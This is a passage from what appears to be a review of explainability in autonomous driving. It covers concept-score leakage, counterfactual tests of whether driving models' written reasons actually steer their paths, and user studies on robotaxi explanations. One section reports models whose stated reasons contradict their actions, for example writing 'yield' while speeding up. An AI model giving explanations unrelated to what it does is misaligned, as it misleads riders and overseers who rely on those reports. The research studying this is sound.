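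*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage with the same entropy, H, that measured the uncertainty of Omeiza's explanations:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the decision, c is the yes-or-no label and ĉ is the soft score. The formula takes the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the label is known, and subtracts what remains once the exact score is known as well. Suppose the car stops in half of the scenes labeled "no stopped vehicle", so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the exact score lets an engineer predict the decision correctly nine times out of ten, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits have leaked through the score, since the label is the same in all of these scenes.

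The first version of CW-Net is vulnerable to this because C passes on its raw scores, called logits, without first converting them to the range from 0 to 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measures that cover logits as well as probabilities. One measures the extra information a learned concept carries about the final answer, and another measures the extra information it carries about the other concepts. The paper also presents pairs of models that do about equally well on the usual tests but leak different amounts, so precision and F1 scores can't show how much a model leaks.

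There is some circumstantial evidence of leakage in CW-Net. A planner that recognises its concepts this poorly but still drives within 1% of the best must be getting good information from the scores, since it has no other source. But the 23% comes from the first version and the 1% from Tomov's account of the finished work, in which the concepts may be more accurate. The driving benchmark may also be so easy that mediocre planners do about as well as good ones.

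Rounding every score to yes or no would stop most of the leakage, but it would discard information a planner needs. A "yes" for "approaching stopped vehicle" is the same at 5 metres and at 40. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes a similar argument against the usual view that leakage is always harmful. No list of concepts is complete, and a model limited to the listed ones does badly when an important one is missing, such as scales in an animal classifier. Some leakage keeps such a model accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign as long as the model still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts by hand, but also points out that with an incomplete list, no concept model can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not.

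That defence works better for accuracy than for explanation. A rider who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" loses very little if the vehicle score also encodes the distance to the vehicle, but she gets the wrong reason if it also encodes the presence of a pedestrian. Either kind of extra information could improve the driving, and both might count as benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's test.

The test would suit CW-Net well, though. Engineers could lower the displayed concept's score in each of several hundred stops, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the planner then chose to drive on. That would give a rate instead of three striking cases. They would also need to vary things the concept doesn't name, such as pedestrians at the kerb, and check that its score didn't change.

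### Written reasons and the path

CW-Net calculates its decision only from the concept scores. In driving models that write their reasons, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, the part that calculates the path receives the camera images along with the text, so it can calculate the path from the images without using the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that outputting a path doesn't show that the model's written reasoning caused it. The survey adds that faster models may keep the driving gains from learning to reason in words but lose the faithfulness of that reasoning.

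Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by letting a model write its reason, changing that text and having the model recalculate the path from the same images. In one edit, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right". In others, they negated the decision, substituted a sentence from another scene, deleted the text or replaced it with dots. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase that kept the meaning and subtracted its effect. As a comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

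The results below, from 349 real driving events, are average shifts of the path in metres. The two columns for edited text exclude the effect of a paraphrase.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA more than reversing the text's meaning did. The same was true of a fourth model, ORION, which was tested on other scenes. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, was the most sensitive to meaning. A false reason moved its path about a fifth as much as removing its visual input did. But deleting the reason made almost no difference, which suggests that the model would usually have driven the same way without writing anything.

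A weak response to false text can also make the car safer. If the text describes a clear road but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should act on the camera images. A model whose text fully controlled its path would give faithful explanations, but it could also drive into people when the text was wrong. Developers have to decide how much of that risk to accept for more faithful explanations, and most would probably accept very little.

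Manalu and colleagues also checked, without changing the text, whether the car went the way the model had written. With AutoVLA, it did in 187 of the 202 scenes where the model had written left or right. The results were no better than chance for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121). For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical "left" path and the typical "right" path ended one centimetre apart.

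That figure is startling, but the test may be harsh on the Alpamayo models because it goes by which side the path ends on. A car may move right to pass a stopped truck, as the model wrote that it would, and then return to its lane, so that its path ends roughly where it would have ended anyway. On a bend, the curve of the road determines which side the path ends on. The researchers also show individual scenes in which the path did contradict the words, so the test doesn't explain all of the mismatch. It is unclear how common these real contradictions are.

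Another experiment removed the object the model had given as its reason from the camera images, using software that also erases shadows and reflections. This comparison is needed to test whether the object caused the decision. All three models tested stopped mentioning the missing object, which is encouraging, since a model that relied on stock phrases might have kept mentioning it. However, the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

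*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites work by Priyadershi and Frtunikj that found a closer link between the written reason and the path. They disturbed the sensor readings that Alpamayo-R1 receives, and the path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reason changed as when it stayed the same. Both this result and that of Manalu and colleagues can be true, because a disturbance big enough to change the text is probably big enough to change the path as well. A change in the text would then be a useful warning that the path may have changed, even if the text had no influence on it.

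### Can training make the reasons faithful?

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between text and path, which Alpamayo's developers rewarded, is necessary but not enough. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful. In 200 scenes, an annotator compared what an Alpamayo model wrote before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

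Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check five links: whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They then used the results to reward a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the share of outputs that passed all five checks rose from 27.7% before this training to 61.4% after it. A model rewarded only for accurate paths reached 43.4%, and its paths were slightly closer to those of human drivers. After training with Pinocchio, the path still did not fit the written justification in 29% of cases.

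Gemini both judged these results and labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from, so Pinocchio was partly learning to match the judgments of the model that evaluated it. In the researchers' comparison with four human annotators, however, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

The models did much worse with rare dangers. The researchers used AI to add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then counted how often a model recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason. Their model did so in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%. That is about five scenes against three, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but then steered without slowing down. The model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should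 slow down but sped up. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, so the low scores may partly reflect the artificial pictures.

Passing all five checks wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could write a consistent explanation but calculate the path without using it. CW-Net prevents this, except for any information that leaks through the scores. But it can name only the concepts on its list, while a model that writes sentences can mention something nobody thought to include, such as a fallen tree.

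For a car already on the road, catching mismatches as they happen may be more practical. *Drive the Thoughts* studies software that compares the written reason with the planned path during the drive. A robotaxi could use such a check to hold back "yielding to cyclist" when the planned path shows no sign of slowing. Like NVIDIA's check during training, it would miss a message that gives the right manoeuvre but the wrong cause. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that developers who want a guarantee that the car will stay within certain limits still rely mainly on rule-based safeguards outside the driving model. Those safeguards make the car safer, but they also recreate the situation on Motional's track, where the planner had produced one path and something else applied the brakes.

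## What should the car say, when, and in what form?

A robotaxi can give the right reason for a stop but give it too late, during a phone call or on a screen that nobody is looking at. Researchers have tested the wording, timing and form of such messages, but many of the participants were driving, and most of the others were in simulators or watching videos at home.

### The action, the reason or both

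A Stanford experiment, often cited in later research, tested whether a message should give the car's action, the reason for it or both. For *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students aged 18 to 27 drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students steered, but the car braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard a what-explanation ("Car is braking"), a second heard a why-explanation ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard nothing.

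The students who heard the full sentence ran off the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing only what the car was doing encouraged drivers to leave everything to it, including the steering, which it was not controlling. Students who heard a reason also rated the car higher for qualities such as intelligence and reliability (24.3 against 21.4 for those who heard none, apparently out of 40). But the full sentence put students in the worst mood, and the reason alone seems to have put them in the best. The study is usually summarized as showing that giving both the action and the reason is safest, while people prefer the reason alone.

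Both parts of that summary rest on thin evidence. The messages significantly affected only one of six driving measures, running off the road. If they made no difference, chance would still produce a result this strong about 1.1% of the time, and researchers testing six measures normally want that figure below 0.8% (5% ÷ 6). Students also never chose which message they preferred, since each heard only one kind. The mood scores are hard to interpret too. Koo and colleagues state that a higher score means a better mood, but they give 15.57 for the group they describe as least positive and 11.75 for the most positive. They may have forgotten to reverse the printed scores. If the stated scale is right, though, the full sentence put students in the better mood.

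Robotaxi riders can't steer off the road, so only the findings on mood and acceptance could apply to them. Even those may not apply, because Koo and colleagues attribute the bad mood to overload: a driver who hears the full sentence has to think about both the car and the obstacle while steering. However, Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that 39 drivers in a simulator preferred more information, although it might slow their response to hazards.

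Passengers' own requests are probably a better guide. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded the explanations that 29 people aged 20 to 67 wanted while riding through real traffic in South Korea. The car seemed to drive itself, but a trained driver was at the wheel behind glass that passengers couldn't see through, an approach called the Wizard of Oz method. The researchers told passengers that this person was there only because of regulations and would drive only before and after the test route. No passenger reported noticing that the person was driving during the test.

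For about half an hour, the passengers looked at their phones, read, ate snacks or watched the road. Whenever they wanted an explanation, they said "now" and then specified what it should contain. They made about 130 requests, 50.7% for the action alone and 49.3% for the action and the reason together. Nobody asked for a reason alone, such as "Obstacle ahead". This may not mean much, since people who compose an explanation aloud tend to use a full sentence, such as "the car stops because the traffic light is red".

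When the car slowed, stopped or set off again, passengers often wanted a reason, usually one involving a traffic light or the traffic ahead. For turns and lane changes, they typically wanted to know only what the car was doing. This makes sense, because a turn follows from the route, while a stop could have many causes.

Two of the same researchers later went further in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025), writing that passengers need to understand what the car is doing "rather than why". According to a machine-written summary, *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology, found instead that explanations of the car's reasoning work better than descriptions of its actions. The review included 59 of the 266 articles identified in a search that ended in April 2024, a few months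 before *TimelyTale* came out.

Almost half of the passengers' requests included a reason, which doesn't quite fit either conclusion. The requests support giving both the action and the reason for a stop, but often just the action for a turn. Waymo's "yielding to pedestrians" gives both in three words, less than half the length of the sentence that supposedly overloaded Koo's students. How specific the reason should be also depends on how often the car gets it right.

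### Factual and sympathetic wording

Messages with the same purpose can also differ in tone. "Braking because a pedestrian is crossing" is a rational explanation, one that appeals to facts. "Don't worry, we're slowing down to keep everyone safe" is an affective one, which appeals to feelings. (Both sentences are invented.)

Jin, Le and colleagues, in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, compared rational and affective explanations in an online experiment with 270 valid participants. Each person watched videos of 15 to 25 seconds, filmed from inside a simulated car, that showed one of three situations. The car was either following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person experienced their situation with no explanation, with a rational one and with an affective one, and the explanations used both voice and text.

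Both styles worked slightly better than no explanation. Affective explanations lowered perceived risk by 0.34 points on the rating scale and raised trust by 0.27, while rational explanations lowered perceived risk by 0.25 and raised trust by 0.16. Affective explanations also scored 0.18 points higher than rational ones on emotional experience, but Jin and colleagues report no such advantage for trust or perceived risk.

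The analysis appears to treat the 810 ratings as coming from 810 people, when 270 people gave three each. This probably does little harm to the comparison of styles, because everyone rated all three. But it overstates the evidence that participants were more satisfied with explanations of emergency braking and lane changes than with those of ordinary following.

Perceived risk fell even though the driving was presumably the same in all three conditions. A sympathetic sentence that doesn't give the reason therefore has the same weakness as the standard reassurance in Waymo's leaked instructions.

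*Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025) makes a related distinction between two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust comes from judging what the car can do, and affective trust comes from feeling comfortable with it. Jin and colleagues report a single trust score, so we can't tell which kind rose. The difference could matter after a near miss, because a rider who trusts the car to detect pedestrians reliably can revise that belief, while a rider who trusts it because its voice is soothing has less to revise.

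### Messages computed from a planner

Koo and colleagues wrote their messages in advance for events they had planned, but a working robotaxi has to produce a message for whatever happens. In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025) developed software that does this by turning content from a stochastic planner's reasoning into notifications in real time. A stochastic planner allows for uncertainty about what will happen next.

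In the online test, 800 people experienced simulated automated drives. Those who received the notifications reported less misunderstanding than those who saw only a changing display. The measure was subjective, so it doesn't show that they could have predicted the car's next move.

The other benefits depended on the viewer. Understanding rose among people who had used driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, and among those who hadn't but did not distrust them. Trust rose only in a narrower set of participants, including people over 60 who had used such features and did not distrust them.

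A finding in a subgroup needs more caution than one in the whole sample. Dividing people in two by age, by experience and by prior trust gives eight groups. Even if the notifications had no effect on trust in any of them, there would be about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of finding a statistically significant effect in at least one group at the usual 5% level. Goldman and colleagues may have chosen their groups in advance or corrected for this, but the result for older users still needs repeating before a company bases a design on it.

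A message can evidently reduce confusion without raising most people's trust. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the aim is calibrated trust. A rider who now understands that the planner's assessment of a merging lorry was uncertain may have good reason to trust the planner no more than before.

### Before or after the car acts

Earlier experiments gave explanations at different moments, so their results were hard to compare. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared the moments directly. At the University of Michigan, 32 people with an average age of 27 sat in a stationary Nissan Versa surrounded by screens. The simulated car was at Level 4, and nobody had to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each.

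On one drive, the car explained nothing. On another, a neutral male voice gave the explanation seven seconds before the car acted, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the voice gave the explanation within a second after the action, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the fourth, the car described the situation in advance and asked for permission to act, and it did not carry out its plan if the person refused.

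After each drive, participants answered six questions about trust, each on a seven-point scale. They rated their preference for the car on eight adjectives, such as "helpful" and "smart", their anxiety on four adjectives, such as "fearful" and "uneasy", and their mental workload from 0 to 20. After the last drive, they ranked all four drives by trust.

Trust ratings were highest when the explanation came first, and the difference from each of the other conditions was statistically significant. Participants also preferred this car to the silent one and to the one that asked permission. But explaining in itself had no clear effect. When Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives and compared them with the silent drive, neither trust nor preference differed significantly. "Explanations after the fact don't seem to do much," as Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, put it in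 Newman, in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*

Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings above those for silence, and participants considered the car that asked less intelligent than the one that explained before acting. But when they ranked the drives by trust, they placed the permission drive about level with the one where the car explained before acting and ahead of the one where it explained afterward. People may mean something different by "trust" when they rank drives than when they answer questions about competence and dependability.

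Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Du and colleagues calculated that 32 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a large benefit is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. Anxiety was also low, averaging 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left little to reduce. People in a parked car know that they can't crash, so an explanation might still calm someone whose robotaxi has just braked hard on a real street.

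Another weakness in the comparison of timing is that the conditions had mostly different events, according to the published list. In the "before" drive, the car met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. The "after" drive included a truck that had stopped abruptly. If the events in that drive were more alarming, they could account for some of the lower trust.

Other work does support explaining first. Du and colleagues cite experiments by Koo and by Forster in which advance messages improved people's attitudes towards the car. In an experiment by Körber, an explanation after a takeover request improved understanding but not trust. The participants in those studies used lower levels of automation. The Queensland reviewers also recommend explaining before the action, but call for more research on the best moment. Their search period covers all of these experiments,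 so their recommendation is probably based partly on the same evidence.

Neither GridDriver nor Alpamayo-R1 plans as far as seven seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in that time. A robotaxi could announce a detour, a turn or a lane closure on its map seven seconds ahead, but not a stop for a cyclist who has just pulled out from behind a van. Riders most want explanations for sudden stops like this one.

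An explanation given after a sudden stop may be more useful than the Michigan experiment suggests. The "after" messages in that experiment described actions the car had already finished, such as changing lanes. But if a robotaxi stops in the middle of a block, it is still stopped three seconds later, and the rider is still wondering why.

### Showing what the car detects

A display can avoid part of the timing problem by showing the surroundings all the time. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlaps with *TimelyTale*'s, tested this in vehicles on real roads. Kim and Kim describe its platform as another Wizard of Oz arrangement, in which a person secretly drives. The passengers felt real acceleration and braking while mixed reality, which combines computer graphics with a view of the real surroundings, added the displays to the windscreen.

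MIT CSAIL, the MIT computing laboratory that took part, describes two kinds of display. The perception display picked out objects such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians. The attention display was a heat map of hazardous areas, produced by a neural network trained on car crash data. Passengers saw one display or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. That makes six conditions, and the seventh was presumably a drive with no display.

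The perception display improved perceived safety, trust, usability and passengers' awareness of the situation without adding to their mental burden. According to MIT CSAIL, showing it constantly also reduced anxiety. The combined display increased confidence when passengers saw it only at risky moments. Kim and colleagues suggest using estimated traffic risk to decide when to show information, especially if passengers are receiving too much of it.

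The benefit came without any explanation of why the car acted. Passengers who see a highlighted pedestrian and feel the car slow down can work out the reason, or think they can. A red patch on the road is harder to interpret.

But a human was driving, so neither display could show what had caused the car's movements. For example, the software could have highlighted a bus the driver never noticed. The experiment supports Waymo's decision to draw nearby road users on its screens. It shows that the displays change how passengers feel, but it can't show whether the added trust was deserved.

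### When to speak and when to stay silent

Passengers in *TimelyTale* wanted an explanation 4.5 times on average during a ride of about half an hour, but two of the 29 never asked for one and another asked 19 times. A car that spoke at every traffic light would annoy the two who never asked, and a car that spoke four or five times would leave out most of the explanations wanted by the passenger who asked 19 times.

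Passengers asked for explanations most often while relaxing or looking out of the window, and less often while reading or using their phones. Some of the busy riders may have asked less because they didn't notice what the car did, so this doesn't necessarily mean they wanted less information. A rider who misses a gentle stop may still want to know about it when she looks up two minutes later and the car hasn't moved.

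Kim and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict these requests from the car's movements and the passenger's body. The best one, which used readings from a wristband that measured pulse and sweating, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for moments with and without a request, so guessing would score 50%. With only the car's speed, pedals, steering and motion, the accuracy was 84.3%, and riders would not need to wear anything.

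The prediction is less useful than it sounds. Kim and colleagues labelled the five seconds before and after each request as moments that needed an explanation, so the network was partly detecting people who had already asked. They also split the training and test data by request, apparently not by passenger, so the network could be less accurate for a first-time rider who behaves differently from the 29 passengers.

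*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested simpler rules for when the car should speak. Its 41 participants were aged 19 to 30; 31 were men, and 33 had no experience of automated vehicles. They wore a virtual-reality headset that put them in the front passenger seat of a simulated car. They could still see their own hands and a real phone through a window in the virtual scene.

One version of the car's voice agent spoke at every event. A selective version spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers fixed these choices in advance. When both versions spoke, they played the same recording. Participants rated each message or silence from 1 to 7. In each pair of scores below, the first is for the version that always spoke.

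| Passenger's activity | Event | Selective agent | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Pedestrian crossing | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Watching the road | Roadworks | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Phone task with pauses | Emergency vehicle | Spoke at once | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Phone task with pauses | Later arrival time | Waited | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
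| Watching a video | Drop-off point blocked | Waited | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Watching a video | Slight slowdown | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Waiting to give messages worked best, making them more appropriate and less of an interruption with no significant loss of usefulness. Silence was suitable when the car slowed slightly, but it was unclear whether it was suitable for the pedestrian or the roadworks, even though the passengers were watching the road and could see both. One participant wanted to hear about important events because a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Another didn't need the car to describe things that were obvious through the windscreen.

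Across all six events, the selective agent cut the interruption score from 3.71 to 2.14, but average trust stayed almost the same, at 4.95 and 4.96. Passengers who already trusted self-driving cars tended to favour the selective agent, while those who didn't wanted to hear more. The correlation between prior trust and the difference in appropriateness was 0.79, which is very strong for this kind of research. A company that tunes its messages to what regular riders prefer could therefore make the car too quiet for newcomers.

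The rest of the ride seems to affect how participants rate a message. Both agents played the same emergency-vehicle message at the same moment, but participants found it slightly more interrupting when it came from the selective agent (2.46 against 1.90), perhaps because a voice is more noticeable in a quiet car.

Passengers' pupils also widened more when the agent didn't mention the pedestrian or the roadworks. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that the passengers were still following events on the road. But pupils can widen with alarm as well as attention, so the passengers may also have been less at ease without the message.

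### Riders who are not looking

Passengers in *TimelyTale* spent 42% of their time on their phones and another 11% reading books. A screen or a marked-up windscreen is of little use until they look up. Speech reaches them straight away and leaves their eyes free, but it can compete with a call or a film. In the virtual car, messages felt most interrupting to people watching a video.

The Queensland reviewers favour combining forms such as speech and pictures when each adds something distinct, and otherwise recommend visual explanations alone. For example, a spoken "stopping for an ambulance" adds something if the screen shows where the ambulance is. Reading aloud a sentence already on the screen adds little for a rider who can see it, but it may be the only way to inform a rider who is blind or has their eyes shut.

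Hamid and colleagues compared speech only with complete silence. They did not test soundless on-screen messages like Waymo's usual ones, which might keep most of the usefulness lost when the car says nothing.

There is much less evidence for vibration. The drivers in Koo's simulator felt the brake pedal push back, but this imitated real braking rather than conveying a message. Newman reports that the Michigan researchers planned to extend their explanations to sight and touch. A pulse in the seat could prompt a deaf rider to look at the screen, or alert someone wearing headphones that the car needs an answer, but it can't convey that a cyclist has pulled out. After a hard stop, the rider has already felt a stronger physical signal than a pulse in the seat.

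### The design rules the evidence supports

None of these experiments used paying riders in a working robotaxi. The strength ratings below are judgements about how well each rule would apply to such riders.

| Rule | Strength of the evidence | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| For an unexpected stop, give the action and the reason in a few words | Moderate. Passengers often asked for both, but nobody compared the wordings on robotaxi riders | 29 passengers with a hidden driver (Kim and colleagues, *TimelyTale*). Koo's 64 student drivers seemed to prefer the reason alone |
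| For a turn or lane change, the action is usually enough | Weak to moderate. It comes from one set of requests | The same 29 passengers |
| Explain before acting when the car knows early enough | Moderate for trust, with no effect found on anxiety | 32 people in a stationary simulator (Du and colleagues), and drivers in earlier studies |
| Show the road users that the car has detected | Moderate for trust and perceived safety. It is no evidence that the trust is deserved | Passengers on real roads with a hidden driver (Kim and colleagues, 2023) |
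| Announce emergencies at once and save routine news for a pause | Moderate for reducing interruption, with no gain in trust | 41 people aged 19 to 30 in virtual reality (Hamid and colleagues) |
| Briefly acknowledge important events even when riders can see them, and let riders choose a quieter setting | Weak to moderate. Messages were more useful than silence, but opinions differed | The same 41 people, especially those with little prior trust |
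| Use a friendly tone only alongside the reason | Weak. Tone had small effects on feelings, and keeping the reason is a matter of honesty | 270 people watching short videos online (Jin and colleagues) |
| Add speech for riders who are looking away | Weak to moderate for sighted riders. For blind riders, the case rests on access | Participants in the 59 articles that the Queensland reviewers included |
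| Use vibration only to attract attention | Untested in these experiments | Nobody |

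## What happens when an explanation is wrong or reveals a fault?

Even a short, well-timed message can be wrong. Suppose a robotaxi brakes for a woman crossing the street on foot, and a voice announces "stopping for cyclist". The perception software may have recognised her as a pedestrian, and the program that writes the messages may have chosen the wrong word. In that case, the car drove well but gave the wrong explanation. Or the perception software may have mistaken her for a cyclist. The message is then faithful, because it states what the planner was reacting to, and it reveals a fault in perception. The rider can't tell from the message which fault occurred.

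Researchers in San Diego have studied wrong explanations of good driving, and researchers in Oxford have studied explanations that reveal mistakes in the car's perception. The two groups' participants heard some nearly identical sentences.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

In an online study, *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long. The scenes drew on a US government list of situations that often lead to crashes, and included a pedestrian jumping into the road, an object falling off the vehicle ahead and a hidden stop sign at night. The researchers made 27 scenes but analysed only the 24 in which the car drove correctly. They dropped the other three because the car had broken the speed limit, crossed the centre line or yielded improperly.

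Each participant watched nine scenes three times, in random order. The driving was identical each time, and only the explanation changed. A voice spoke the explanation as the car acted, and the same words appeared on the dashboard. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. The worst version also got the action wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

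After each video, participants rated three things from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves.

| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
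| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

After adjusting for differences between people and scenes, a wrong reason lowered comfort by 1.08 points, satisfaction by 3.24 and confidence in the driving by 1.46. When the action was wrong too, they fell by 1.85, 4.16 and 2.29. The share of people who wanted to take control rose by about 12 percentage points with a wrong reason and 20 with both errors. Judging by the published standard errors, individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points, so confidence in the driving fell by about 0.6 standard deviations with a wrong reason and 0.9 with both errors. These effects are substantial, and the order of the three versions was very consistent across the scenes.

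Predictably, people were less satisfied with wrong explanations. More surprisingly, they also rated the driving lower, although it had not changed. When Kaufman and colleagues asked what mattered in deciding whether to rely on the car, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important than the car's driving ability (3.96 for the action and 3.91 for the reason, against 3.49, on a five-point scale). The study's design probably encouraged this, because only the explanation changed between versions of a scene, and participants who saw the same clip three times could guess what the researchers were interested in.

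The design probably also made the effects larger than they would be in a robotaxi, because two thirds of the explanations were wrong and participants had little to do but watch and listen. Participants were young, with an average age of 23.6, and 73.7% were women. Many were undergraduates who took part for course credit. They rated videos, so they didn't have to worry about whether a car they were riding in would stop.

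The wrong explanations don't seem to have lowered participants' trust in self-driving cars in general. Participants answered questions about that trust before and after the session, which included 18 wrong explanations. The only significant change was that they felt they understood less about why the cars make their decisions.

No explanation in the experiment got the action wrong but the reason right, so the results can't show which kind of error does more harm. Kaufman and colleagues still advise designers to put describing the action correctly first, partly because of participants' comments. One wrote that a wrong reason affected their confidence, but less than a wrong action did. This advice is easy to follow for a robotaxi with fixed messages, but harder for driving models that write their own reasons, because their text sometimes doesn't match the car's path.

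### Are people wrong to doubt the driving?

The participants' reaction may be reasonable, even though the car drove equally well in all three versions. They were asked about the car's driving *ability*, which includes how it would drive on other streets. Twenty seconds of good driving is weak evidence of that, and a wrong explanation may be useful evidence.

How useful it is depends on where the explanation comes from. Imagine that one car in ten has poor perception software, that such a car names the wrong kind of road user at one stop in five, and that a sound car does so at one stop in fifty. (The figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, a rider who hears a wrong message should raise her estimate that the perception software is poor from 10% to

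(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53%

If the messages come from a separate language model that makes as many mistakes in good cars as in bad ones, her estimate should stay at 10%. A rider normally doesn't know which design her car uses, so it is reasonable for her to suspect the driving by default, especially since engineers want explanations to come from the planner.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could help riders judge the driving and the explanations separately, for example by giving each its own indicator. They add that this could mislead riders if the two systems are in fact connected. A company also faces an awkward choice, because telling riders that a wrong message has no bearing on the driving also tells them that the messages don't reveal much about why the car does what it does.

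The opposite problem arises when riders don't notice an error. Kaufman and colleagues point out that anyone who knows how to drive can check a car's explanation against the road, whereas few patients could check an explanation of a medical scan. They also cite a study by Cabitza and co-workers in which non-experts tended to believe an AI system's wrong explanations. Robotaxi riders who are blind or looking at their phones are in much the same position as those non-experts. They will take wrong messages as true, so the errors won't make them trust the car less.

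### Dangerous and difficult scenes

Participants also rated how risky each scene would be in real life and how hard it would be to drive. For each extra point of perceived risk, comfort fell by 0.43 points, confidence in the driving by 0.22 points, and the share of people who would have relied on the car by about 7 percentage points. But that share rose by about 6 percentage points for each extra point of perceived difficulty. Kaufman and colleagues think people hand over hard tasks because they doubt they could do better themselves. This may apply to parallel parking on a busy road, one of the scenes.

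The seriousness of the error also mattered. The researchers sorted the wrongly announced actions by whether they would have caused a crash if the car had carried them out. When they would have, confidence was a further 0.45 points lower and satisfaction a further 0.46. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, but that could be chance, and there was no significant effect on the choice to take control. This pattern makes sense if participants took the announcement as a sign of what the car might do, since a car that announces it is turning into oncoming traffic is more worrying than one that announces it is taking the wrong exit.

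Danger and difficulty also changed how much comfort people lost when the reason was wrong. Each extra point of perceived harm made the loss 0.43 points smaller, while each extra point of difficulty made it 0.26 points larger. The smaller loss in dangerous scenes doesn't seem to be because comfort was already low, since the loss didn't shrink in the same way when both the action and the reason were wrong. The ratings for harm and difficulty were also closely related (a correlation of 0.69 over only 24 scenes), which makes it hard to separate their effects. These results don't justify a company tolerating wrong reasons in dangerous situations.

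### Explanations that expose misperception

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers would rather not know about small mistakes in a car's perception. The 39 participants (28 men and 11 women, aged 18 to 59) wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in an arcade seat with a steering wheel and pedals. After driving by hand for two minutes to get used to the simulator, each person took three automated rides through a simulated city, each lasting roughly four to five and a half minutes, and could not take over the driving. The researchers varied the order of the rides and told participants that each was in a different vehicle.

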